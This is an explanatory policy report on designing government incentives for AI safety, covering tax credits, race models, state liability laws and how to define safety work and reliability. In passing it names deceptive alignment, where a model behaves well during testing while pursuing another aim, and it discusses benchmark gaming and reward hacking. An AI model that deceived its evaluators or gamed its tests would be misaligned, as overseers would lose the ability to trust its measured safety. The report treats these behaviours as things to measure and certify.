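# Defining Eligible Safety Work and Reliability for AI Safety Incentives

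## Safety incentives and the two definitions they depend on

A safety incentive is a benefit that a government offers for work on artificial intelligence (AI) safety, or for AI systems that are safer than the alternatives. The benefit may be money, preference in public purchasing or protection from lawsuits. Companies can ignore it, which is the main difference from a mandate. Two detailed plans for such incentives appeared in the United States in 2025 and 2026. Both rely on tax credits (sums subtracted from the tax owed).

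To decide who qualifies for a safety incentive, officials need a definition of safety research if the state pays for that research, or a definition of reliability if it pays people who buy reliable systems. Neither definition is settled, which causes much of the difficulty in designing these incentives.

### Why developers may spend too little on safety

The economic case for safety incentives is that a company can sell a more capable model, but if that model helps a criminal or fails in a hospital, much of the harm falls on people who never bought it. *Racing to Safety*, a 2026 SMU Law Review article by Eyal-Cohen and Arbel, calls this a market failure and estimates that AI labs invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* adds that a company considering only its own finances will invest too little in safety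 research, because it cannot charge the public for the benefits.

Advocates of both plans point to OpenAI. In 2023 the company promised a fifth of its computing power to a new "superalignment" team working on severe risks from AI. Less than a year later OpenAI disbanded the team, and both of its leaders resigned. *Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) puts the share that the team received at 1 to 2 per cent. One promise by one company is weak evidence about the industry, but it illustrates how easily a company can break a voluntary commitment.

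There is an obvious reply, which is that safer products are easier to sell. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, tests how far that goes with a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing companies that build on its system. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice, cost those companies money and cost the provider nothing directly. The provider first chooses how much to invest in safety and then bargains with each company over an access fee. Each company adds safety work of its own, and finally they compete for customers. A company's total level of safety investment is

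k + n^ρ

where k is the amount of safety training data the company adds, n is the provider's amount, and ρ (between 0 and 1) measures how well the provider's general data carries over to the company's particular task. Accident costs fall as this total rises.

Tsoy finds that competition generally pushes the downstream companies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. The provider may invest less than that amount, because its work benefits every customer and it recovers only part of the value through fees. The customers would collectively be willing to pay for more, but they don't end up doing so because each bargains with the provider separately. On these assumptions, the company that makes the underlying model is more likely to underinvest than the companies that use it.

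It does not follow that the subsidy should go to the provider. As long as the downstream companies are investing at all, each one tops up its total to the same level,

(βbA/λ)^(1/(1+β))

Here λ is the unit cost of the company's safety data, b is the size of the accident costs, A is the sensitivity of its profit to its costs, and β is the speed at which extra data reduces accidents. A subsidy to the provider raises n, but the companies usually cut k by the same amount, leaving the total unchanged. The total rises only if the provider's work already exceeds what the companies would choose for themselves. A subsidy to the companies lowers λ and raises the total. If β is 1, for illustration, covering a quarter of their safety data costs raises the total by about 15 per cent. Tsoy's model leaves out catastrophic risks, which are central to Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's case. Companies have little reason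 to add protection against a disaster that would mostly harm other people, so the argument for paying providers is probably stronger for those risks.

Money can also do harm if it goes to the wrong recipient. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, 2023) finds that subsidising a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, while subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious than its rivals can often be harmful. This is a reason to fund safety work rather than companies with a good reputation, which makes the definition of that work more important.

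### The forms an incentive can take

A research credit reduces the tax bill of a company that does safety research. The usual precedent is the 1983 American credit for "orphan drugs", medicines for diseases too rare for treatments to be profitable. Arbel stresses that drug companies already had plenty of money. The credit changed where they spent the next dollar, and a credit for AI safety would have to do the same for rich AI laboratories.

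A buyer's credit goes to the customer. In Arbel's example, a business is comparing two AI providers, and only one comes with a tax credit of, say, 10 per cent on each token (the unit of text by which providers bill). The tax advantage for energy-efficient appliances led manufacturers in Korea, Japan and China to redesign products for the American market. A buyer's credit could similarly influence foreign developers who are out of reach of American regulators.

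Governments are also large customers, and they can use a procurement preference to favour suppliers or systems that meet a safety condition. Arbel proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would combine priority in federal purchasing with faster security clearances and access to government data. Legal protection costs the treasury nothing directly. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would shield developers of the most advanced models from liability for critical harms if they did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. The RISE Act, listed in Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), would give certain developers a similar immunity at the federal level.

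Incentives for safety work include grants, which pay for it in advance, and prizes, which pay for it afterwards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies* argues for federal support of research on AI reliability and security. In Congress, the AI Grand Challenges Act would have the National Science Foundation offer prizes of at least $1 million, and American Action Forum's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Tracker* lists the safety and transparency of AI systems among the possible subjects. Arbel proposes adding a presidential medal with no cash award, reasoning that laboratories compete for status as well as money.

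### The two American proposals

The shorter plan, *AI Security Tax Incentive*, is a two-page memo from March 2025 by Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group in Washington. It would give developers a 25 per cent tax credit on qualifying research in eight broad areas, but only if spending exceeds the previous year's. A company claiming the credit would have to publish its findings, with redactions where security requires them, and maintain a public safety framework that sets out how it assesses risks, protects its systems and responds to incidents. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the scheme and could consult other agencies on definitions. The credit would expire after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

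A tax credit is worth little to a company with no profit to tax, and many AI developers lose money. Haykel, who explained the plan on the group's behalf, suggests making the credit refundable or transferable for these companies, so they could take it as cash or pass it to another taxpayer.

Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's plan is wider, combining a credit for safety research, a credit for buyers of secure AI products, and a mechanism for taking back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spending the proceeds on public safety work. A 2025 draft also included escalating tax penalties. Narotzki, a tax scholar at the University of Akron who reviewed the draft, describes surcharges for preventable risks, such as deploying a system that foreseeably harms critical infrastructure, and the recapture of earlier benefits after a significant safety failure. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's main political claim is that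 a tax incentive can make safety research profitable without making capabilities research unprofitable.

No legislature appears to have taken up either plan. Axios reported in 2025 that Americans for Responsible Innovation would press Republicans to include its credit in that year's budget package. The most similar bills in American Action Forum's tracker would fund training instead. The AI Workforce Training Act would refund 30 per cent of the cost of teaching employees about AI, and the American Leadership in AI Act includes a 50 per cent credit for cybersecurity training.

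Arbel's case for incentives relies on the view that Washington has little interest in mandates, which was easier to defend in April 2026 than by the autumn. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), Senate negotiators were by September discussing a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. The bill was unlikely to pass, since President Trump had suggested that existing powers were enough, and Nix (2026), in *The Fight to Rein In AI Is Dividing Washington*, found lawmakers far from agreement. Reuters could not establish what would count as "reasonable", so a mandate runs into the same problem of definition as a subsidy.

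### What each credit needs

A company claiming the research credit submits its salaries, computing bills and a description of its projects. To decide which projects are safety research, the tax inspector needs a definition of eligible safety work. How well the company's products behave is irrelevant to the claim.

With a buyer's credit, by contrast, the claimant might be an accountancy firm that subscribes to an AI service and knows nothing about the developer's research budget. The inspector only needs to check whether the service is on the list of qualifying products, but whoever draws up that list needs a definition of reliability and a way to test for it. Arbel would have certifiers assess properties that include resistance to hostile inputs and to deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well during testing while pursuing some other aim. Recapture depends on the same definition, because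 the state must decide what counts as a failure before it can take money back after one.

*Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future* (Arbel, 2025) called the buyer's credit an "AI Reliability Credit", but a year later it had become an "AI Safety Usage Credit". Reliability and safety are different properties. Engineers define reliability as the probability that something works without failure for a stated time under stated conditions. A system that gives competent help to every poisoner who asks is reliable in that sense but unsafe, while one that crashes half the time may be harmless.

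The remaining incentives also depend on these two definitions. Grants depend on what counts as safety work, as does legal protection offered in return for a published protocol. A purchasing preference for verified systems depends on how reliability is defined. Prizes can use either definition, depending on what the judges measure.

Schemes that reward products usually borrow their tests from an existing system of standards, which has four parts:

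- A **standard** is a published document, agreed in a recognised body, that sets out requirements or a method of testing. The 2025 draft looked to two sources of standards: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government agency.
- **Conformity assessment** is the work of checking whether a product, process or organisation meets a standard. The maker can do it, or a customer, or an independent body.
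- **Certification** is a written statement by an independent body that the product, process or organisation meets the standard.
- **Accreditation** is a check on the checkers. An authority examines a laboratory or certification body and confirms that it is competent and impartial.

The standard for a refrigerator specifies how to measure electricity use and sets the maximum allowed. An accredited laboratory takes the measurement, a certification body issues the certificate, and the tax office checks only the certificate. This works because everyone agrees on what a kilowatt-hour is. But a certificate covers only what the standard covers, which matters for AI because certifying a company's development process doesn't prove that a particular product performs well.

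### Why common definitions matter

The first argument for using the same definitions across schemes, rather than letting each scheme write its own, is that shared definitions are easier to check. Narotzki notes that tax authorities may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI, and that without accepted measures they will struggle to tell real efforts from superficial ones. Arbel concedes that separating safety research from general capability work is the most serious objection to a research subsidy, but thinks it would be irrational for a laboratory to devise elaborate ways to divert such modest sums. This seems too optimistic, because a company could instead relabel work it was going to do anyway, with only some extra paperwork. A definition shared by several agencies would at least let an inspector draw on outside experts and earlier rulings.

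Companies also need to know that they will be treated the same as their rivals, and small differences in wording can prevent that. Suppose a developer builds a test to detect whether a bank's lending model turns down applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally creditworthy applicants from another. The Americans for Responsible Innovation memo covers methods for "identifying and mitigating discriminatory outcomes", so the project clearly qualifies. In Haykel's explanation of the same plan, the corresponding item is methods for ensuring that "all users enjoy comparable benefits". The users of a lending model are the bank's staff, not the applicants, so a strict inspector could refuse the claim. The developer would then lose a $1 million credit, assuming the project cost $4 million and all of it counted.

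Loose definitions also allow double payment. The 2025 draft counted training staff in secure AI design as safety spending, but the memo's list does not include it. The same course might also qualify under the AI Workforce Training Act. For a course costing $5,000 per engineer, that bill would return $1,500, and a 25 per cent safety credit that accepted training would return another $1,250, so the public would pay 55 per cent of the cost. According to the American Action Forum summary, the bill forbids claiming several tax benefits for the same training expenses. Enforcing that rule depends on inspectors recognising the same expense when a company claims it elsewhere as "research on secure design".

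The last reason for shared definitions is that they make results comparable. If every company had counted something different, Congress could not sensibly decide whether to renew a credit after ten years, and two countries could not learn from each other's results. Legislators have begun to borrow definitions across borders. Under the Illinois bill, a developer that agrees to be bound by the European Union's safety and security requirements would count as having met the state's own. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* describes a House draft bill that would have federal agencies form coalitions with like-minded governments on AI standards.

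Sharing definitions can entrench a poor one in many places at once. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue that tax policy has to match the specific harm it addresses, and a scheme aimed at fraud may reasonably reward different work from one aimed at biological weapons. The two could still use one set of categories and choose different items from it. Deciding when to set and revise the definitions is harder. The 2025 draft favoured starting with broad but verifiable categories and refining them later, on the grounds that waiting for perfect measures would favour capability over safety. Arbel would revise the certification criteria once or twice a year. Revising them that often would keep them close to the research, but certificates issued in different years might then mean different things.

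## Choosing whether to reward spending, practices or results

Before writing either definition, a drafter has to decide whether to reward spending, practices or results. Suppose the aim is to stop AI models from helping people make nerve agents. A government could reward spending by refunding part of the salaries of the team working on the problem. It could reward practices by favouring developers that follow a written testing procedure before each release. Or it could reward results by paying a fixed sum to any developer whose model withstands a month of attempts by outside chemists to extract a recipe.

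### What each option requires

A spending scheme needs a list of eligible activities and a rule about which costs count. Much of the appeal of a research tax credit is that tax inspectors already know how to check payrolls and invoices. But companies can exploit the scheme by relabelling ordinary work as safety work. Even honestly claimed work may not improve safety, because a failed project gets the same refund as a successful one. This is a serious defect if the state wants safer products next year, but a less serious one for basic research, where nobody knows in advance which project will succeed.

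To reward practices, the drafter must specify procedures and the evidence a company must keep. Inspectors can read the test records and interview staff. But a company can complete every step without letting the findings affect any decision. Americans for Responsible Innovation cites reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Team rushed its safety evaluations of the GPT-4o model in 2024 to keep the company ahead of competitors. An internal analysis after the launch found that the model exceeded OpenAI's own standards for harmful persuasion. A rule that only required tests before release would probably have counted that launch as compliant.

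A scheme that rewards results needs a measure and a pass mark. ZEW, a German economic research institute, proposes paying developers when they reach milestones on safety benchmarks, standard sets of test tasks. It compares this to advance market commitments, in which governments promise to buy a vaccine if someone develops it. The state pays nothing if the developer fails, and it doesn't need to audit costs. But unlike a vaccine trial, which measures disease in people, a benchmark measures only behaviour on a list of tasks. A developer can train a model on similar tasks until it passes without making it much safer on other tasks. Paying only after success also favours companies that can afford to wait for the money.

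### How a race affects the choice

Even with no cheating at all, the three options can have different effects, because developers respond to each other. Jensen, writing with Nicholas Emery-Xu and Robert Trager, studied this with a model of developers racing to build a powerful AI system. Each one buys computing power at a price r per unit and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s). Its performance is

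p = B·X_p^β

and its safety is

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ)

B and A measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while β and α measure how quickly output grows with computing power. The important parameter is θ, which measures how much harder it gets to make a system safe as it becomes more capable.

The number s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, so s = 9 means a 90 per cent chance. A developer's chance of winning the race, q, is its share of everyone's total performance. In the main version of the model any developer can cause a disaster, and the chance that none does, σ, is the product of all their individual chances, s/(1+s). The winner receives a prize worth 1. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and each developer suffers a cost d. A developer's expected payoff is therefore

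σq − (1 − σ)d − r(X_s + X_p)

A developer that moves computing power from safety to performance keeps the whole gain in performance (q) but bears only part of the harm from lower safety (σ). All developers have this incentive, so the race ends up more dangerous than they would like.

The equations have no neat solution, so Jensen and co-authors had a computer adjust each developer's choices in turn until none could gain by changing. They then checked the paper's claims across many combinations of parameter values. The results are patterns observed in the model rather than proved theorems.

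One of these is about a discount on all computing power, given equally to identical developers. A discount that multiplies both kinds of computing by a factor c multiplies safety by c^(α − θβ), so it makes the race more dangerous if θ is greater than α/β. If α and β are both 0.5, doubling all computing raises the odds of safety by 19 per cent when θ is 0.5, but lowers them by 16 per cent when θ is 1.5. Nobody has a good estimate of θ for real AI systems, so a general computing subsidy could make the race either safer or more dangerous.

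If only one developer gets the discount, a small subsidy can provoke rivals into cutting corners to keep up, but a very large one pushes the chance of a safe outcome towards 1, because rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can concentrate on safety. This assumes the prize is fixed, so the leader gains nothing from extra performance once it is sure to win.

Whether subsidising the more safety-conscious developer helps or harms also depends on what "safety-conscious" means. If it means believing that safety is hard to achieve, the subsidy reliably helps only when the developers' beliefs differ greatly and only the winner can cause a disaster. If it means fearing a disaster more, subsidising the careless rival is often better. In *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, Jensen suggests this is because the careful developer cuts safety less when at a disadvantage.

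### Restricted and conditional subsidies

These results apply to unrestricted subsidies, which developers can spend as they like. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, Jensen's summary of a follow-up paper with the same co-authors, compares three alternatives: a restricted subsidy that pays only for safety research, a conditional subsidy on all spending for developers certified to reach a threshold level of safety, and a penalty for developers that miss the threshold. All three generally improve safety more than an unrestricted subsidy. The conditional subsidy and the penalty can be significantly more effective than the restricted subsidy, both in cost and in safety gained.

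A restricted subsidy loses some of its effect because a safer race is also more worth winning, which encourages developers to spend more on performance. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*, which describes a related model, calls this risk compensation. Cheaper safety could raise the total risk, but only under assumptions that are unlikely to hold in practice.

A conditional subsidy depends on the level of safety a developer will reach after receiving the money, so a careful company cannot qualify on its past record and then use the subsidy to race. Its rivals have the same offer, so they have a reason to become safer rather than more reckless.

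A calculation with the 2023 equations gives some idea of the possible difference, although the figures are illustrative and appear in neither paper. Take two identical developers, each with a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster, so that the total risk is 19 per cent. Let α, β and θ all be 0.5 and let a disaster cost each developer as much as the prize is worth. The government spends about 5 per cent of the prize's value on each developer:

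- An unrestricted 28 per cent discount on computing power reduces the risk to about 18 per cent.
- Halving the price of computing for safety alone reduces it to about 15.5 per cent, although computing for performance also rises by 13 per cent.
- A 24 per cent discount on everything, paid only to developers that reach safety odds of 14 to 1, reduces it to about 13 per cent. Each developer does better by qualifying than by ignoring the offer.

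The certificate in the follow-up paper relies on an auditor inspecting spending plans. This is enough in the model because everyone knows the formula that turns computing power into safety, but no real auditor has such a formula. Without one, a condition that appears to test results actually tests planned spending, and the advantage shown by the model may disappear.

The effect of a minimum safety requirement also depends on how strict it is. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models one general-purpose developer and one downstream company that adapts its technology. A weak minimum that applies only to the downstream company can reduce safety, because the developer leaves more of the safety work to that company. Tsoy finds no such effect in a model that includes competition between downstream companies. In that model, minimum requirements raise safety investment,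 but strict ones cut profits and might drive the provider out of the market.

Penalties save public money, and developers may dislike them less than expected, because each might accept a safer strategy if it were sure its rivals would do the same, and a penalty provides that assurance. In research described by the University of Chicago Harris School of Public Policy, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita similarly argues that companies may support common rules because these reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. The case for rewards is stronger if the government also wants rapid progress. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2020) found in *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* that rewarding companies that follow safety measures can, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping their choices safe.

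### Paying for one task among several

Jensen's model treats safety as a single quantity, but in practice safety involves many tasks, some much easier to measure than others. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in 1991. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), which applies their work to AI, describes the main result as a distortion of effort towards measurable tasks.

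A simplified version of the argument has a developer putting effort t₁ into a task that the government can measure and t₂ into one that it cannot. The total cost is C(t₁, t₂). The government pays b for each unit of t₁, while the developer values each unit of t₂ at m for its own reasons. It adds effort to each task until the cost of a little more equals the benefit, so C₁ = b and C₂ = m, where the subscripts denote marginal costs. Raising the payment then changes the unmeasured effort by

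dt₂/db = −C₁₂ / (C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

The denominator is positive under the usual assumption that costs rise at an increasing rate. The result therefore depends on C₁₂, which measures how more work on one task changes the marginal cost of the other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) gives the standard terms. Tasks are substitutes if more work on one raises the marginal cost of the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

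Suppose the same ten engineers improve a model's score on a published test of refusing dangerous requests and also look for dangers nobody has thought of. These tasks are substitutes, so a bonus for the test score takes engineers away from the search, and the model could become less safe while its score improves. By contrast, better logging of what a model does helps engineers both pass an audit and investigate strange behaviour, so a scheme that rewards logging would probably encourage some unmeasured work as well.

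Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer who cannot measure an important task may do better to pay a fixed wage than a bonus for measurable tasks. The equivalent for AI safety would be a grant for open-ended research and only modest rewards for test scores. Schemes that reward spending have less of this problem because they can pay for work whose results nobody can measure, but they still disadvantage work missing from the list of eligible activities.

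### State laws that reward practices

American states have mostly experimented with rewarding practices, using legal protection instead of money. The law usually refers to an existing document, such as NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework. This saves legislators from writing technical rules, but somebody still has to decide whether a company has followed the framework.

**Texas** has had such a defence in force since January 1, 2026. Under the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant escapes liability if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. One is an internal review, but only if the company "substantially complies" with the latest version of NIST's profile for generative AI or with another recognised risk framework. Others include user feedback and adversarial testing, in which staff try to make a system misbehave. Neither of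 these requires the company to follow a framework.

The chapter doesn't set a test for substantial compliance or appoint anyone to certify it. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules and decide whether to sue, and a court decides whether the defence succeeds. A company also has 60 days to fix a violation before any lawsuit. Penalties for violations that cannot be fixed run from $80,000 to $200,000 each, so the protection is worth little to a large developer unless it commits many. Its main value may be that companies can look for their own violations with less fear of penalties.

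**Colorado** has abandoned a more ambitious version. Its 2024 law required companies to take reasonable care when using AI for important decisions about people, such as hiring or lending. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) explains that companies could show this care by maintaining a risk programme consistent with the NIST framework. The law also gave a defence to companies that followed a recognised framework and had found and fixed the violation.

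The governor signed a replacement on May 14, 2026, before the old law took effect, and the new one has no such protection. Compliance now means notifying people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones within 30 days, and offering human review and correction of personal data. The attorney general writes the detailed rules and enforces them. The main duties begin on January 1, 2027, but according to Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026), a federal court order temporarily bars the attorney general from starting enforcement.

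Colorado therefore provides no evidence about whether the defence would have made AI systems safer. It does show that a legislature can withdraw a reward after companies have spent money to qualify for it. Jones Walker advises companies that built risk programmes to keep them as good management, but companies may be more cautious about investing to qualify for the next such scheme.

**California** has gone furthest towards private certifiers, although its final law is much weaker than the original proposal. An early version of the bill, SB 813, would have made certification by a state-approved private body an affirmative defence, which a developer could use to defeat a claim for injury or property damage. Legislators reduced this to a presumption of reasonable care that the injured person could rebut. Under the law signed on September 9, 2026, an audit is only "relevant to, but not conclusive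 of" a lawsuit about harm (successive texts in CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026).

The legislature also changed what auditors would look for, in effect moving from results to practices. As late as July, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), the bill included an "advanced safety standard" for systems that substantially exceeded the legal minimum and achieved "demonstrable outcomes". The final law drops that standard and defines an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law. This replaced an earlier definition that covered whether the AI system itself met minimum requirements for safety and reliability.

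Participation is voluntary. The state's Government Operations Agency will designate "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems and may charge for the work but cannot make payment depend on the findings. A court then decides how much an audit counts. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* calls the exact legal meaning unclear. It also reports that an executive order requires the agency to publish its criteria by May 1, 2027. Until then, developers cannot know which auditors will qualify. It may take a lawsuit to establish how much legal protection an audit provides.

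A mandate can also make a reward for practices redundant. National Law Review's *Colorado’s Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* describes an Illinois law, signed in July 2026, that requires certain large developers to publish safety frameworks and, from 2028, to undergo annual independent audits. Giving those developers legal protection for publishing a safety protocol would largely reward them for obeying the law. To change their behaviour, a reward would have to require more than the law does.

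### Comparing the three options

The choice depends largely on what the state can check. Rewarding spending is most practical for exploratory research, while rewarding practices makes sense where experts already trust a procedure to find real faults. Results deserve the largest rewards in principle, but only where testers have a measure that developers cannot easily train their systems to pass.

| Basis of the reward | Cost of checking | Ease of gaming | Closeness to safety |
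|---|---|---|---|
| Spending | Low. Inspectors can use payrolls, invoices and computing bills, though they need technical help to classify projects. | High. Companies can relabel ordinary work. | Distant. Useless projects earn as much as successful ones. |
| Practices | Moderate. Assessors must read records and interview staff. | Moderate to high. Companies can follow procedures without acting on the findings. | Intermediate. It depends on whether the procedure finds faults and the company fixes them. |
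| Results | High. Testers need expertise, access to the system and a supply of new tests. | High for a published benchmark, lower for varied tests that developers cannot predict. | Closest, but only for the harms that the tests cover. |

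## Defining eligible safety work

A scheme that pays for safety work must first distinguish research from ordinary business activity, then safety research from other research. Governments have made the first distinction for decades, but there are far fewer precedents for the second.

### Tests for whether work is research

The United States already gives companies a tax credit for research in general, under section 41 of the tax code. The IRS's *Audit techniques guide* (2005) breaks the definition into four tests, and a project must pass all of them:

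1. The spending is a research cost "in the experimental or laboratory sense", connected with the company's business.
2. The work aims to discover technological information, which means that it relies on the physical or biological sciences, engineering or computer science.
3. The company intends to use the findings in a "business component": a product, process, program, technique, formula or invention that it sells, licenses or uses in its own trade.
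4. At least 80 per cent of the research on that component belongs to a process of experimentation. The company identifies an uncertainty, identifies alternatives that might resolve it and evaluates them, in order to improve the component's function, performance, reliability or quality.

The uncertainty requirement is fairly easy to meet. A company has to weigh alternatives, but it doesn't have to discover anything new to its field, and the project can fail. eCFR's *Qualified research for expenditures paid or incurred in taxable years*, the Treasury regulation with the detailed rules, gives the example of a company that needs to spread web traffic across several servers. The company is doing qualified research if it designs and systematically tests several new algorithms, but not if it chooses a standard method without testing any others. By the same reasoning, an AI company that designs and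 compares several of its own filters for dangerous requests would probably qualify, but one that installs a purchased filter would not.

Some of the exclusions fit AI safety badly. Section 41 excludes routine testing for quality control, debugging a product that is ready for sale, developing staff training programmes, and all research in the social and behavioural sciences. A study of why doctors believe a confident but mistaken chatbot would not qualify. Debugging a dangerous flaw that users found a week after release probably wouldn't either. The business component test is also awkward for basic research. Someone studying how deception arises in AI models in general may have no product in mind, although a large developer could usually point to its next model.

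The other established definition is in the OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015*, which governments use to compile statistics on research and development (R&D). An activity counts if it is novel, creative, uncertain in its outcome, systematic (planned, budgeted and recorded), and transferable or reproducible, so that other researchers could use the results. For a business, "novel" means new to the company and not already in use in its industry, which is a stricter test than section 41's. The manual is otherwise broader than section 41, covering the social sciences and "feedback" R&D, where a problem that appears after launch leads to new research.

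The manual's examples apply quite well to AI. Routine blood tests are not R&D, but a special programme of blood tests for patients taking a new drug is. In software, developing original encryption and security techniques counts as R&D, but using standard ones does not. Similarly, asking every new model a standard set of dangerous questions would not count, but inventing a way to detect a danger that nobody has tested for would.

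Neither definition mentions safety. Section 41 includes "reliability", but only as one of four acceptable aims, alongside performance. A project to make a model answer twice as fast passes both sets of tests as easily as a project to stop it from helping poisoners, so the safety condition has to come from outside these definitions.

### Four ways to add a safety condition

The simplest method is a list of subjects. The Americans for Responsible Innovation proposal has eight, which Haykel describes roughly as follows:

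- AI security: protection against hostile attacks and unauthorised access
- AI alignment: approaches to making AI systems follow human values
- Transparency: interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and explanations of what a system does
- AI governance: oversight frameworks and risk management practices
- Data privacy: methods that preserve privacy
- AI safety: robustness and fail-safe mechanisms
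- Fairness: methods for giving all users comparable benefits
- Human-AI collaboration: effective ways for people and AI systems to work together

With a list, companies can know in advance whether their work qualifies, and an inspector can apply it without judging the quality of the research. But much commercial work fits under this list's eight headings. Redesigning a chatbot's interface is arguably research on human-AI collaboration, and training a model to handle misspelled questions makes it more robust. Officials would still have to define each heading, so the list is only a starting point.

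Section 41 excludes social science research, which includes much of the research on governance and on human-AI collaboration. If Congress added the eight areas to the existing tests without changing that exclusion, much of the work in those two areas would not qualify.

Another option is to define eligible work by its stated purpose. Section 41 already does this, and it works there because the permitted purposes refer to features an inspector can examine. In the regulation's example, a company that surveys customers about which shade of green to paint its widgets gets no credit because the purpose is cosmetic. It is much easier to claim that almost any work is meant to reduce risk. For some software, eligibility under the regulation depends on what the company intended when development began, and a safety scheme could similarly require a statement of purpose dated before the work starts.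 This would prevent companies from adding a safety purpose when they file their taxes, but they could still include one in every project plan.

A scheme could instead look at the effect on risk, and pay only for work that makes harm less likely or less severe. This is closest to what the public wants. It also excludes honest failures, which both section 41 and the Frascati Manual accept as research, and it needs a way to measure risk. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent cover only risks that people already know about, while 79 per cent rely on simple pass or fail rates. Such rates can mislead. In one example, the model Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8 per cent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 per cent of those involving hate or toxic content, which look like similar results.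 Yu and colleagues multiply the share of requests that get through by how often users make such requests in practice:

exposure = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

With prevalences of 0.05 and 0.14 per cent, the expected exposure is about six times higher for the hateful content. Even this figure does not measure how much harm each answer does.

The last approach is to let experts decide case by case, as funders of safety research do. AISI's *How to apply* limits the Alignment Project, a fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute, to research that contributes to the alignment and control of AI systems. It advises unsure applicants to apply and let the institute decide. Assessors then judge whether a proposal is relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and whether the team can deliver it. The AI developer Thinking Machines, in its *Safety Research Grants*, similarly considers how directly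 a proposal addresses important problems in model safety. For proposals about testing, it also considers "construct validity", meaning whether the proposed metrics capture what they are supposed to measure.

Only the relevance criterion in each programme defines safety, while the others measure quality. Leaving relevance to experts has an advantage, because they can recognise useful work with an unpromising title. For example, Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists among its featured projects "Fundamental Limitations of the Test Time Compute Paradigm", about systems that do extra computation while answering. An inspector with a list of subjects might well classify that as capability research.

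But a grant-maker has a fixed budget and can turn down good applications, whereas a tax credit normally goes to everyone who meets the conditions. A company refused a credit will want to know why its rival got one. The Alignment Project's first round had about two months between the application deadline and the planned decisions. That is reasonable for a few large projects, but it would be far too slow for reviewing every line of a tax return. There may also be too few independent experts, since many people who understand this research work for the companies that would claim the credit.

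### Where safety and capability overlap

All four approaches face the same difficulty, which is that it isn't obvious whether making a model more capable makes it safer. A more capable model makes fewer accidental mistakes but can do more damage if a criminal uses it. The best-known empirical study of this problem is *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024), named for the practice of presenting capability gains as safety progress. It investigates which safety benchmarks a company could improve simply by building a stronger model.

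They began with a table B of scores, with a row for each model and a column for each of 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common-sense reasoning. After putting the columns on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of tests, PC₁, on which the models differed most. The general capability score of model i is then

(B · PC₁)ᵢ

For the 26 chat models in the sample, this single number captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the table. Ren and colleagues then ranked the same models by each safety benchmark and calculated how closely each ranking matched the ranking by capability. A correlation of 100 per cent means the order is the same, zero means there is no relation, and a negative figure means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. They treated anything below 40 per cent as low. The capability tests had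 an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another.

| Safety benchmark or measure | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating demographic groups alike in decisions | 33.2% |
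| Calibration error | Matching stated confidence to accuracy | 20.1% |
| TAP | Resisting automated attempts to bypass safeguards | −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Around half of the benchmarks tracked capability closely. It was hard to guess which ones from a description. Two measures of calibration, for instance, gave opposite results. One was the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between a model's stated probabilities and what turns out to be true. Its correlation with accuracy was 95.5 per cent, compared with 20.1 per cent for the calibration error in the table. The reason is that the Brier score adds two things together. If a model is right with probability p when it states confidence c, the score is the average of

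(p − c)² + p(1 − p)

and only the first term is about calibration. Suppose one model is right 60 per cent of the time and always says so, and another is right 95 per cent of the time and always says so. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05 (lower is better). A company that switched from the first to the second could report a fivefold improvement in a "safety" measure without doing any work on calibration.

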